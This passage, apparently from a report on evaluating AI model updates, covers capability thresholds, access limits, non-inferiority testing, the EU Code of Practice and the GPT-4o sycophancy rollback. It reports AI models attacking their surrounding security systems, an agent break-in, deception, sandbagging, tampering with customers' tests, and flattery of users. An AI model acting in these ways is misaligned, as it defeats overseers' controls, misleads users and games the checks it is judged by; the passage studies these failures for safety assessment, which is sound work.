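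A low success rate can also be enough for an attacker, who can keep trying. A model that fails all of 40 tasks could still have a true success rate of about 7%, by the calculation used for the 300 clean trials. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker who made that many attempts on a live system would probably be detected, but someone searching published software for flaws could make them in private.

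Goemans and colleagues apply the argument only to attacks that resemble known ones, because nobody can design an easier version of an attack nobody has thought of. For new kinds of attack, they rely on monitoring after release and a promise to revise the safety case. They also state their overall threshold in words, as "no unacceptable cyber risk", because they think tying test scores to a numerical limit would suggest more rigour than exists. That seems right, though it leaves a lot of discretion to whoever decides what is unacceptable.

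### Assuming that the model has crossed the threshold

As models improve, they start to pass the easier tasks that test for a dangerous ability, and the evidence may neither establish the ability nor rule it out. The developer can then treat the model as if it had crossed the capability threshold. To do this, it only has to admit that it cannot rule the ability out. OpenAI describes its tests as one-sided, because a low score can help show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score does not establish that the model has reached it.

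Anthropic used this approach in 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, a set of stronger protections against theft of the weights and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed these protections. But the model had clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on important tests, and the company could no longer rule out the need for them.

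Anthropic did rule out the need for still stronger protections. The bound depends on this step, because the argument works only if the true level is no higher than the one the developer has prepared for. The company also said it might remove or adjust the protections it had adopted if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

By December 2025, OpenAI was likewise assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg news item. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and six months later it faced the question of whether to treat one as Critical, its top level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

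OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. OpenAI still tightened its security, paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

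Astra scored 100% on an existing test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. When experts set it to work on a well-protected browser and operating system, it found more flaws and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical.

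If the company had waited for that evidence before acting, Astra would have spent another 25 days in development under weaker controls. The case supports taking precautions, but one confirmed suspicion cannot show how often such suspicions are false. A developer also has less reason to check whether a suspicion was correct once it has adopted the stronger safeguards.

### What the precaution costs and what it leaves undecided

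OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 18 August, many tasks involving Astra were still waiting for more secure systems. OpenAI was responding both to concerns about Astra and to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and it did not separate the effects of the two.

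OpenAI's safeguards also burden customers. The company warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks unrelated to security. It expected them to interfere more at launch than it ultimately intended. If Astra had in fact been below Critical, defenders would have lost time unnecessarily.

Anthropic could rule out the level above the one it assumed for Opus 4, but OpenAI's scale has no level above Critical. A successor to Astra might be ten times better at hacking and still get the same label, so OpenAI cannot use the scale to decide when an update needs stronger safeguards than Astra's. The scale also does not measure conduct, and conduct was the reason OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

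Once a developer assumes that a model is at the top level, limiting the risk depends on whether the safeguards work. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company should "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In its September announcement, OpenAI aimed to prevent malicious use robustly and to detect and contain unauthorised actions quickly, but it gave no standard for judging whether it had met either aim.

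In tests that tried to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. About one request in twelve still got past the refusals, though there are further safeguards behind them. Outsiders cannot tell what refusal rate would have been too low for release.

### Limiting what the model can reach

A developer can also limit harm without knowing what the model can do, by restricting who uses it, which tools it has or how much work it does. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers, and later to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. This approach relies on the claim that the people who get the model will not use it to cause the harm in question, which the company's 2025 framework calls "trust-based access". For a model that might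 misbehave by itself, the corresponding claim is that its permissions and connections don't allow it to do serious damage.

To support these claims, the developer needs evidence about the limits more than about the model. It has to check who its users are and whether they could share their accounts or lose control of them. It also has to test whether an ordinary account can reach the restricted features and whether a capable model can break out of its closed environment.

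Limits on volume work well for harms that add up. The 300 clean trials could not rule out a failure rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures a day in an assistant handling a million tasks a day. If the developer admits only 200 customers and lets each run at most 50 tasks a day, the same rate would produce 100 failures a day. A cap helps much less against a harm that only has to happen once, such as the theft of a powerful model's weights. To prevent that, the developer has to remove the means, for example by cutting the model's connection to the internet.

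The bound no longer holds once the limit fails. A criminal may buy a trusted customer's password, or an employee may copy the weights. The model itself may also get around the limit. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* raises this possibility for highly autonomous systems, which might obtain tools or access that nobody meant to give them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests where its instructions were to develop attacks, while Astra never did. A limit on a model like Sol has to withstand deliberate attempts to break it, so a written instruction to stay within the limit would provide little protection.

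Developers also tend to loosen access restrictions, because they earn more from a widely available product and defenders reasonably want access. Each loosening weakens the bound on risk, so it needs its own review. Access restrictions cannot bound the risk of open weights at all, which is why OpenAI needed worst-case testing for gpt-oss.

### Why low, medium and high can mislead

The usual tool for combining the capability and exposure scales into a single rating is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) proved that such grids can put risks in the wrong order.

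This example has the same structure as one of his. Suppose a grid divides probability at 50% and loss at $500 million. A hazard is rated low if it falls in the lower half of both scales, medium if it falls in the upper half of only one, and high if it falls in the upper half of both.

| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $350 million | Low | $140 million |
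| B | 60% | $150 million | Medium | $90 million |
| C | 15% | $600 million | Medium | $90 million |

Of these three hazards, the one with the greatest expected loss gets the lowest rating. In all three, the probability and the loss in billions of dollars add up to 0.75. Among all hazards with that sum, except those exactly on a boundary, any hazard rated medium has a smaller expected loss than any rated low. Someone who used the grid to choose between a medium and a low hazard would always be wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin and being right half the time.

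The example depends on likelihood falling as severity rises, which is realistic for AI, where petty misuse is common and catastrophes are so far hypothetical. Cox also showed that if every risk with the top rating must be greater than every risk with the bottom one, a grid cannot give its top rating to anything in the lowest band of probability, even a catastrophe. That band includes probabilities close to zero, and multiplying even a huge loss by such a probability gives a very small risk.

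Such scales have a reasonable defence. Experts who could not defend the difference between 0.1% and 0.3% may still agree that one event is much more likely than another, and a grid lets them record this without inventing figures. Ranking errors can also be limited. If each band covers a factor of ten and the rating depends on the sum of the two bands, a risk can outrank another that is nearly ten times greater, but not one that is a hundred times greater. Cox recommended using risk matrices with caution and explaining the judgements they contain. His proof does assume that each risk has a true probability and loss, which nobody knows for a changed model, but not knowing the correct ranking does not justify trusting the one the grid produces.

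This criticism mostly does not apply to OpenAI's High and Critical levels, because each is a point on a single scale of ability and determines which safeguards the company must have. The 2025 framework dropped the levels "low" and "medium" because they played no part in the company's work on preparedness. A good test of any such scale is whether each level changes a decision, since a level that changes none gives only the appearance of analysis. OpenAI's 2026 framework describes its tiers for cyber risk as an attempt to "quantify model capabilities", but the tiers are descriptions in words.

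A developer can't infer from the labels that a Critical model with restricted access poses a medium risk, because the restriction might halve the risk or divide it by a thousand. It is safer to state the model's Critical rating and the access restriction separately, with the evidence for each, and to say what would happen if the restriction failed.

### Putting a bound on version 2

To bound the risk that criminals use version 2 for hacking, the developer could train a copy of it to attack networks, remove its refusals and test it with good tools. Outsiders could not normally retrain version 2 like this because it runs on the developer's own servers, so a result below the threshold would leave more room for error than it did with gpt-oss. But the developer should not count on such a result. Poor time management and giving up too early were among the main things that held gpt-oss back, and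 several hours of rewarded coding might well correct both. If the copy crossed the threshold, version 2 itself might still be below it, but the developer would need another argument to show this.

A worst-case test can also cover future updates. Suppose the developer had given a copy of version 1 much more hacking training than any planned update would involve, including long tasks, and the copy had stayed well below High. Version 2 would then be unlikely to cross the threshold after a modest amount of ordinary coding training. Developers that update their models often could save a lot of work this way, though they would have to repeat the test as elicitation improved.

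For an inability argument, version 2 has to attempt the 40 simulated break-ins that version 1 failed, in sessions of several hours, along with some easier exercises. If it fails all the break-ins but solves exercises that version 1 could not, the old conclusion may still hold with a smaller margin, and the developer should schedule the next review sooner. If its coding has improved greatly but its hacking scores have not changed, the developer should suspect that the tests are faulty or that the model is sandbagging before accepting the scores.

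If the results are unclear, the developer can treat version 2 as High in cybersecurity and add the corresponding safeguards. This would inconvenience some customers who do legitimate security work. The choice is sound if the developer can rule out Critical and has tested the safeguards on version 2 itself.

None of this would reveal whether version 2 tampers with its customers' tests, because tampering is a matter of propensity. Limits on use would help more. The developer could restrict sessions to one hour, the longest that version 1's testers tried, but that would defeat the purpose of the update. It would be better to let version 2 work for several hours on a copy of the customer's project, with no internet access and no permission to alter the tests, and to require a person to approve the result. Version 2 could still write code that passes the tests without solving the problem, so the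 person approving it would have to read the code. If customers got used to approving code without reading it, their approval would no longer bound the risk, even though neither the model nor its settings had changed.

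## Comparing the changed model with one already reviewed

A developer that cannot bound the risk of version 2 of a model may still be able to show that it is no riskier than version 1, without estimating the risk of either. If the developer can show this, and the reasons for accepting version 1 were good and still hold, those reasons also justify accepting version 2.

Comparing the two versions also cancels some testing errors. If the testers' tools are weaker than an attacker's, both versions score lower than they would with the attacker's tools, so the difference between the scores can be more reliable than either score. But if version 2 would gain more than version 1 from better tools, the comparison understates the difference.

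### Four factors and a hidden premise

The argument compares four things: capability, propensity, exposure (who uses the model, with which tools and how much) and safeguards. It runs as follows:

1. Version 2's capability, propensity and exposure are no higher than version 1's.
2. Version 2's safeguards are no weaker.
3. Risk never rises unless at least one of these factors gets worse.
4. Therefore version 2's risk is no higher than version 1's.

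The third step would be true if the developer could compare every relevant detail of each factor. In practice, developers compare summaries, such as an average refusal rate, and risk can rise while every summary stays the same.

Suppose attackers send each version 5,000 requests about malware and 5,000 about poisons (all figures are invented). The two versions have identical abilities, and each has an average harmful compliance rate (the share of harmful requests it carries out) of 3%.

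| | Malware | Poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Help that works, either version | 80% | 10% |
| Harmful compliance, version 1 | 1% | 5% |
| Harmful compliance, version 2 | 5% | 1% |

harmful answers that work, version 1 = 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.8 + 5,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 65

harmful answers that work, version 2 = 5,000 × 0.05 × 0.8 + 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 205

Version 2 gives more than three times as much useful help to attackers because its refusals are now weakest where its abilities are greatest.

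Safeguards can combine badly in the same way. If refusals miss 10% of harmful requests and a filter misses 10% of harmful answers, 1% of harmful requests get past both if the failures are independent, and up to 10% if both fail on the same requests. An update could make both fail on the same requests more often without changing either miss rate.

A less capable model isn't always safer. A compressed model may be worse at recognising harmful requests, or may misunderstand an instruction and delete the wrong files.

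Releasing version 2 alongside version 1 can also add risk even when neither is riskier than the other. If each answers a different 2% of a set of harmful requests, an attacker with access to both can get answers to 4%.

The developer can deal with much of this by sending the same harmful requests through each complete system, with all safeguards running, and counting how many produce an answer that would work. The developer then needs fewer assumptions about how the factors interact, though only for the kinds of harm that the requests cover.

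### What can serve as the reference

The EU's Code of Practice makes the argument a formal rule in its chapter on safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. It lists xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter.

A developer applies the rule to one systemic risk at a time. The Code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. In Samwald and colleagues' text, a model can be a "safe reference model" for one of these risks if it meets three conditions:

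- The developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the model report to the AI Office. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 is excused from this condition.
- The company making the comparison knows enough about the reference model, including its architecture, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. For another company's model, it makes the same assumption only if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
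- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The exception for older models allows reference models that may never have been assessed to the Code's standard. However, a new model normally has to score no higher than its reference, so a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference only for fairly weak models, and the exception matters less as models improve.

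A developer can compare version 2 with version 1 even though they are legally the same model, because the Code's glossary treats each version separately for such comparisons.

### When a model counts as similarly safe

The changed model must then pass three tests to count as "similarly safe or safer".

The developer applies the scenario test after identifying the new model's risks. The model passes only if the developer does not reasonably foresee any way the systemic risk could come about that is materially different from those for the model already reviewed. The nuclear rule includes a similar test for accidents of a different type.

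In the benchmark test, the new model's scores on relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase risk.

The differences test covers everything else. It requires that no known difference between the models could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and that there are no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk has materially increased.

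The developer must allow for uncertainty in the benchmark and differences tests with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". It must also justify its conclusion in the model report, where the AI Office can check it.

The wording of these tests varies between copies. In the Future of Life Institute's web copy, the benchmarks must measure general capabilities as well as those specific to the risk. Samwald and colleagues' PDF refers only to "relevant" benchmarks. Under the web copy's wording, better programming could count against version 2 for every systemic risk, including biological weapons, unless the gain was minor. The PDF lists architecture and affordances among the differences that count, but the web copy leaves them out. Giving a model a terminal would therefore clearly be relevant under the PDF, while under the web copy it would have to fall under "other reasonable grounds".

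A reference model can also lose its status, for example because an incident shows that its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference for any model that relied on it, or to complete the parts of the assessment that were skipped. Six months is a long time to leave a changed model on a discredited assessment, but the developer could not wait that long to restrict or withdraw the changed model if its own risks were unacceptable.

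### Which duties become lighter

The exemptions mainly reduce outside scrutiny.

| Ordinary duty | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|
| Have independent external evaluators test the model | Not required for that risk |
| After release, give independent evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
| Publish a summary of the model report if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |
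| Update the report on a leading model every six months | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |

The developer must still send the AI Office a model report, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It must also still identify the risks, because the scenario test depends on that step.

The Code is less clear about how far the developer may cut its own testing. It mentions reduced parts of the full assessment without listing them all. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy based mainly on the Code, would let a developer run lighter evaluations to confirm "the model remains within established bounds". The developer would still fully assess any risk for which the model did not qualify, and would keep watching for unexpected abilities or behaviour. This is a sensible reading, but METR warns that its sample may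 not fully comply with the Code, so a developer can't assume that the AI Office will accept lighter internal tests.

### The case for the rule

Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, explains the rule using Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. If Anthropic released all three together, showed that Opus, the most capable, was safe, and gave the two smaller models similar safeguards, it would have little left to do for Sonnet and Haiku.

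The argument is strongest here because the reference model is much more capable than the models being compared with it. Even if the tests misjudged Haiku's abilities somewhat, Haiku would probably still be less capable than Opus. An update to the same model lacks this margin for error, because developers usually update a model to improve it.

Good outside testing is also scarce. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), nine organisations tested GPT-5 before its release, and none had continuous access for more than three weeks. The same survey found no mention of external testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. If a developer released 40 updates a year and each needed 20 business days of outside testing for a single risk, three full-time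 teams would not be enough. Those teams would do more good by spending longer on the strongest models.

### How the rule could become a loophole

Campos, who founded SaferAI, calls the clause "pretty broad ranging". He is describing how it narrows the rules to the most advanced models, but a clause this broad could also let a developer avoid scrutiny. The developer chooses the reference model, picks the benchmarks and decides which differences are material. If it concludes that the new model is similarly safe, it no longer has to involve outside evaluators, who might have disagreed.

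The benchmark test offers limited protection. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) note that established benchmarks were not designed to measure systemic risks. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, describes safety benchmarks for these risks as still in development and proposes using them together with capability tests. The Code's requirement that scores be "lower than or equal to" the reference model's also suits only tests in which a higher score means more danger. It would make no sense for refusal rates, where a higher score is better.

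The differences test therefore has to cover propensities mainly on its own, and it counts only *known* differences. A developer that never checked whether version 2 tampers with tests would not know of a difference. OpenAI's footnote 6 has much the same weakness. The Code partly guards against this by requiring model evaluations to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so a developer that ran only a few benchmarks would struggle to defend its conclusion if the AI Office examined it closely.

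The rule seems worth keeping for models well below their reference model. For an update, the AI Office could ask for evidence on propensities and safeguards as good as the evidence on capability.

Applying the rule separately to each risk would help version 2's developer even though the update would not qualify overall.

| Systemic risk | Could version 2 qualify? |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Probably not, because better programming is likely to improve hacking |
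| Loss of control | Probably not, because working unsupervised for hours creates new scenarios |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Possibly, if relevant scores have not risen and refusals are no weaker |
| Harmful manipulation | Possibly, after tests of persuasion and honesty |

Outside evaluators could then concentrate on hacking and on unauthorised actions, which are the likeliest to have changed.

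### Developers that already argue this way

Developers also make such comparisons under their own policies. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the stronger o3, but only to assess worst-case capability. The comparison would not have supported a claim about how often gpt-oss misbehaved.

In its August 2025 system card addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic concluded that the model was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4, so its policy did not require another comprehensive assessment. The company ran a range of safety tests anyway and reported the results next to those for Opus 4. The policy's trigger for reassessment concerned capability, so the evidence about the model's conduct came from these voluntary tests.

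A comparison can also count against releasing the changed model. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it could tell without estimating harm that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Developers often report that an update shows no statistically significant difference from its predecessor. A significance test checks whether the results would be surprising if the two models were the same. With too few prompts, almost no result would be surprising, so a developer could pass this kind of test by using fewer prompts. If version 1 complied with 2 of 100 harmful requests and version 2 with 7, the usual two-sided test at the 5% level would find no significant difference, although the observed rate of harmful compliance had more than tripled.

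Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug is about as good as the standard one. In a non-inferiority trial, they start by assuming that the cheaper drug is unacceptably worse. They decide in advance how much worse would be unacceptable, called the margin, and the drug passes only if the data rule out a difference that large.

A developer can test an update in this way. Suppose harmful compliance is 2.0% in version 1 and 2.4% in version 2, with 1,000 independent prompts for each, and the margin is one percentage point. The standard error measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one sample of prompts to another:

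standard error = √(0.020 × 0.980 / 1,000 + 0.024 × 0.976 / 1,000) ≈ 0.66 points

The one-sided 95% upper bound on the increase is the measured increase plus 1.645 standard errors:

upper bound = 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.66 ≈ 1.5 points

Version 2 fails because the true increase could plausibly be above one point. The difference is still far from statistically significant, since two identical models would show a difference at least this large more than half the time. A developer that used the significance test would have released version 2 on the same data.

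With 10,000 prompts for each version and the same rates, the standard error falls to about 0.21 points:

upper bound = 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.21 ≈ 0.74 points

Version 2 now passes, but this shows only that any loss is smaller than the margin. The corresponding lower bound on the loss is about 0.06 points, which is above zero, so version 2 is probably slightly worse. The developer should report both the pass and the probable loss.

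### Choosing the margin and the number of prompts

The margin is a decision about how much extra harm to accept, and it can't be derived statistically. A margin of one percentage point would allow harmful compliance to rise by half if it started at 2%, and would allow roughly a hundredfold increase in a failure that happened once in 10,000 tasks. Severe failures need much smaller margins, preferably set as a proportion of the old rate, and the developer must choose them before seeing any results.

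Smaller margins require far more prompts. If both versions truly comply 2% of the time, the developer needs about 2,400 prompts per version for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of one percentage point. Reducing the margin to a tenth of a point requires 100 times as many. If version 2 is actually 0.4 points worse, the developer needs about 7,400 prompts per version for the same chance of passing with the one-point margin.

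Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose version 1 complies with 20 of 1,000 prompts and version 2 with 24, and 18 of these are the same prompts. The results then differ on only eight prompts: version 1 alone complies with two, and version 2 alone with six. The standard error of the difference is about 0.28 percentage points and the upper bound is about 0.9, so version 2 would pass with 1,000 prompts. The test is more precise because a difficult prompt no longer counts against only one version. The gain depends on how many prompts both versions comply with, which the developer knows only after the test.

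Requiring a pass in every subject takes even more prompts. If an update has made nothing worse and has an 80% chance of passing in each of 20 subjects, its chance of passing in all of them is only about 1%, assuming the results are independent. Raising that overall chance to 80% would take about 6,100 prompts per subject for each version. For tasks that take hours, the developer has to accept wider margins for most subjects or rely on safeguards that don't depend on the model's behaviour.

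Like the 300 clean trials, a non-inferiority test on ordinary requests provides little evidence about how well the changed model resists determined attackers. To compare the two versions' resistance, the developer needs people who try equally hard to break both.

### How small losses add up

If a test allows a one-point margin, an update that passes may be almost one point worse than its predecessor. If the developer then uses that update as the reference for the next one, each release can lose almost another point. Over five updates, harmful compliance could rise from 2% to almost 7% without a single failed test.

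Smaller losses can also go undetected. In the table below, each update raises the true rate of harmful compliance by half a percentage point. The developer tests each version on 10,000 independent prompts, and for simplicity the measured rates equal the true ones.

| Version | Harmful compliance | Upper bound on the increase over its predecessor | Upper bound on the increase over version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
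| 2 | 2.5% | 0.84 points | 0.84 points |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.88 points | 1.36 points |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.91 points | 1.88 points |
| 5 | 4.0% | 0.94 points | 2.40 points |
| 6 | 4.5% | 0.97 points | 2.91 points |

Every version passes against its predecessor, although harmful compliance more than doubles. Measured against version 1, the second update already fails.

The remedy is to keep the last fully reviewed model as a fixed reference and allow the margin only once, for all later updates together. The railway rule on recent minor changes has the same purpose. The developer has to keep version 1 in working order so that it can be rerun whenever the tests or tools change. The developer should also compare each update with its predecessor to see which training round caused a loss.

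A fixed reference eventually becomes too old to be useful. By version 6, the model may have so many new abilities that it is no longer similar to version 1. The developer then needs a full review, after which version 6 can become the new reference. The reviewers must decide whether a rate of 4.5% is acceptable in itself, because approving it for being close to version 5's rate would let the drift continue.

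The Code of Practice seems to require something close to a fixed reference. A safe reference model must normally have completed the full assessment, so if a developer skipped parts of it for a model because that model was similarly safe, the model should not be able to serve as the reference for the next one. However, a developer could argue that a model has completed the assessment if the developer did everything the Code required for that model, even where exemptions reduced the requirements. On that reading, developers could build a chain of updates, each serving as the reference for the next. The AI Office could prevent this by stating that a model cannot be a reference for a risk if its developer relied on the exemptions for that risk.

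### Searching for differences that nobody predicted

Non-inferiority tests cover only behaviour that somebody thought to measure. Model diffing is a group of methods for finding what else has changed between two related models. The name comes from "diff", a program that lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file.

The simplest methods compare behaviour. The developer gives both versions a large and varied set of prompts, and people or another AI model look for patterns in how the answers differ. Most differences will be trivial, such as a change of tone. To find the more interesting ones, the developer can measure how surprising version 1 would find each answer that version 2 writes. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, so for an answer of T fragments, x₁ to x_T, the developer can calculate

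surprise = (1/T) × Σ log [p₂(xₜ) / p₁(xₜ)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two versions assign to each fragment, given the prompt and the answer so far. The average is near zero if both versions would write much the same answer, and high if version 1 would have been unlikely to write it. Sorting thousands of answers by this number shows reviewers where to start reading. Unlike a refusal test, it needs no list of suspected faults.

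Other methods compare the models' internal activity, which is how Wang and colleagues found the villain feature. That feature could become more active while the misalignment score was still zero, so these methods can give a warning before behavioural tests detect anything.

Wang and colleagues used features learnt from one model, which can miss a theme that exists only in the other. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder to get around this. It learns a single set of features from the internal activity of both models, along with how strongly each feature appears in each model. If a feature appears strongly in version 2 and hardly at all in version 1, the training may have added it. Early crosscoders sometimes labelled shared features as new, so researchers have to check the candidates by other means.

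Narrow fine-tuning can be easy to detect. In 2025, Julian Minder and co-authors compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning as the models read the first few words of unrelated text. The difference revealed a lot about the training data, and when the team amplified it and added it back to a model's activity, the model wrote text resembling that data. An AI agent with access to these differences was much better at working out the purpose of the fine-tuning than agents that could only question the model. But the traces largely disappeared when the team mixed ordinary text into the training data. Version 2's training covered many kinds of project, so its traces may be fainter too.

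Any wide search also produces false alarms. If the developer checks 1,000 features and each has a 5% chance of appearing to change by luck, about 50 will seem to have changed even if none has. The developer should therefore use one set of prompts to find possible differences and a fresh set to confirm them. For version 2, the search might show that a feature connected with hiding mistakes had become more active during long tasks. The developer would then write tasks in which the model had a mistake to hide, and run both versions on them.

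A search that finds no difference between the versions does not show that they are equally safe, because they may differ only on prompts that nobody tried. Comparing internal features is harder when a developer has distilled one model into another with a different architecture, but the developer can still compare the models' answers.

The differences test in the Code gives developers a reason not to look for differences, since a developer may lose its exemption from outside testing if it finds a worrying change but has no known differences to report if it never looks. The AI Office could reduce this incentive by expecting developers who claim that a model is similarly safe to describe how they searched for differences, and by treating a weak search as a reason to require outside evaluators.

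## Approving, releasing and reversing a model update

By now the developer of version 2 has test results, a list of the safety claims in doubt and a comparison with version 1. Someone has to decide whether to release the model, usually while colleagues and customers are waiting for it, and someone has to be ready to withdraw it if releasing it turns out to be a mistake.

### Who does what

The team that trained version 2 knows best what changed, so it should describe the change, including what the training rewarded and any new tools or session lengths. It also has the most to lose from a delay, so other people should choose and run the tests. Anyone who has tried the model should be able to object in writing and get a written answer before launch. The record could fit on one page (the details here are invented).

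| Question | Answer for version 2 |
|---|---|
| What changed? | New weights after reinforcement learning on coding tasks; sessions of several hours |
| Who tested it? | A team that does not report to the head of training |
| Who objected, and why? | One tester, who finds the model "too keen to get the tests to pass" |
| Who decides? | A named executive, who gives reasons in writing |
| Who gets it first? | 1% of customers, for three days |
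| What would reverse the release? | One confirmed case of copied passwords, or tampering in more than 0.1% of sampled tasks |

The developer should fill in the last row before launch, for the same reason it should set the limits in a change plan before training. The tester's objection is the most awkward entry because it comes without a number and all the scores may be good.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

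Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company judges severe risks. The group starts from a Capabilities Report, which contains automated test results. It can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for deeper evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model.

If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI also prepares a Safeguards Report. This sets out how severe harm could come about, which safeguards stand in the way, how well they work and what risk remains. The group then has three options:

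- It is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and recommends release.
- It asks for more tests of the safeguards.
- It finds the safeguards insufficient, and recommends stronger ones or different conditions of release.

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's recommendations, with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee. One advantage is that identifiable executives are responsible and can't blame a committee, but the same executives also answer for the company's revenue. OpenAI wants the recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risk, so the group is supposed to consider the downsides of delay before leadership does.

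OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary, with some limits for sensitive material, and can report suspected violations of the policy. Leadership would therefore find it hard to overrule the group without staff noticing. Outsiders would learn less, because for major releases OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for releasing the model, but not the group's recommendation.

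The group is mainly concerned with severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. If version 2 were High in cybersecurity, the group would also look at safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. Below that level, the group would probably leave a habit of tampering with customers' tests to the ordinary product review. That kind of review failed with an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

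### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

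OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. This one included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

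OpenAI did test the combined model before launch.

| Check | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
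| Release test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process did not yet include this work. The company had to choose between good scores and some testers' subjective doubts. It launched the model because the trial users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over its testers.

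The user trial was a poor check for flattery. The training had rewarded answers that users rated highly, and the trial measured user ratings, among other things, so a flattering model does well on both. The expert testers judged the model on something other than whether it pleased them, so their doubts deserved more weight than they would get from a simple headcount.

OpenAI's choice is easier to criticise in hindsight. Testers often have vague doubts about a new model, and a company that held back a release for every doubt would release very little. Companies could instead turn each doubt into a quick test. For example, testers could have given the old and new GPT-4o the same 200 bad business plans and counted how often each model praised them. Version 2's developer could also respond to its worried tester by reading a few hundred sessions in which version 2 had got failing tests to pass.

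After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. Previously, the tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned malicious users, and the company had used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to block launches. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

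OpenAI's most useful promise is to block a launch on qualitative evidence even when the user trials look good. Unlike a sycophancy test, which can catch only sycophancy, a tester's doubts may reveal a fault that nobody has written a test for. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that, according to an OpenAI model designer, the update also launched with a system message that had unintended effects on the model's behaviour, so retraining may not have been the whole problem.

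### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

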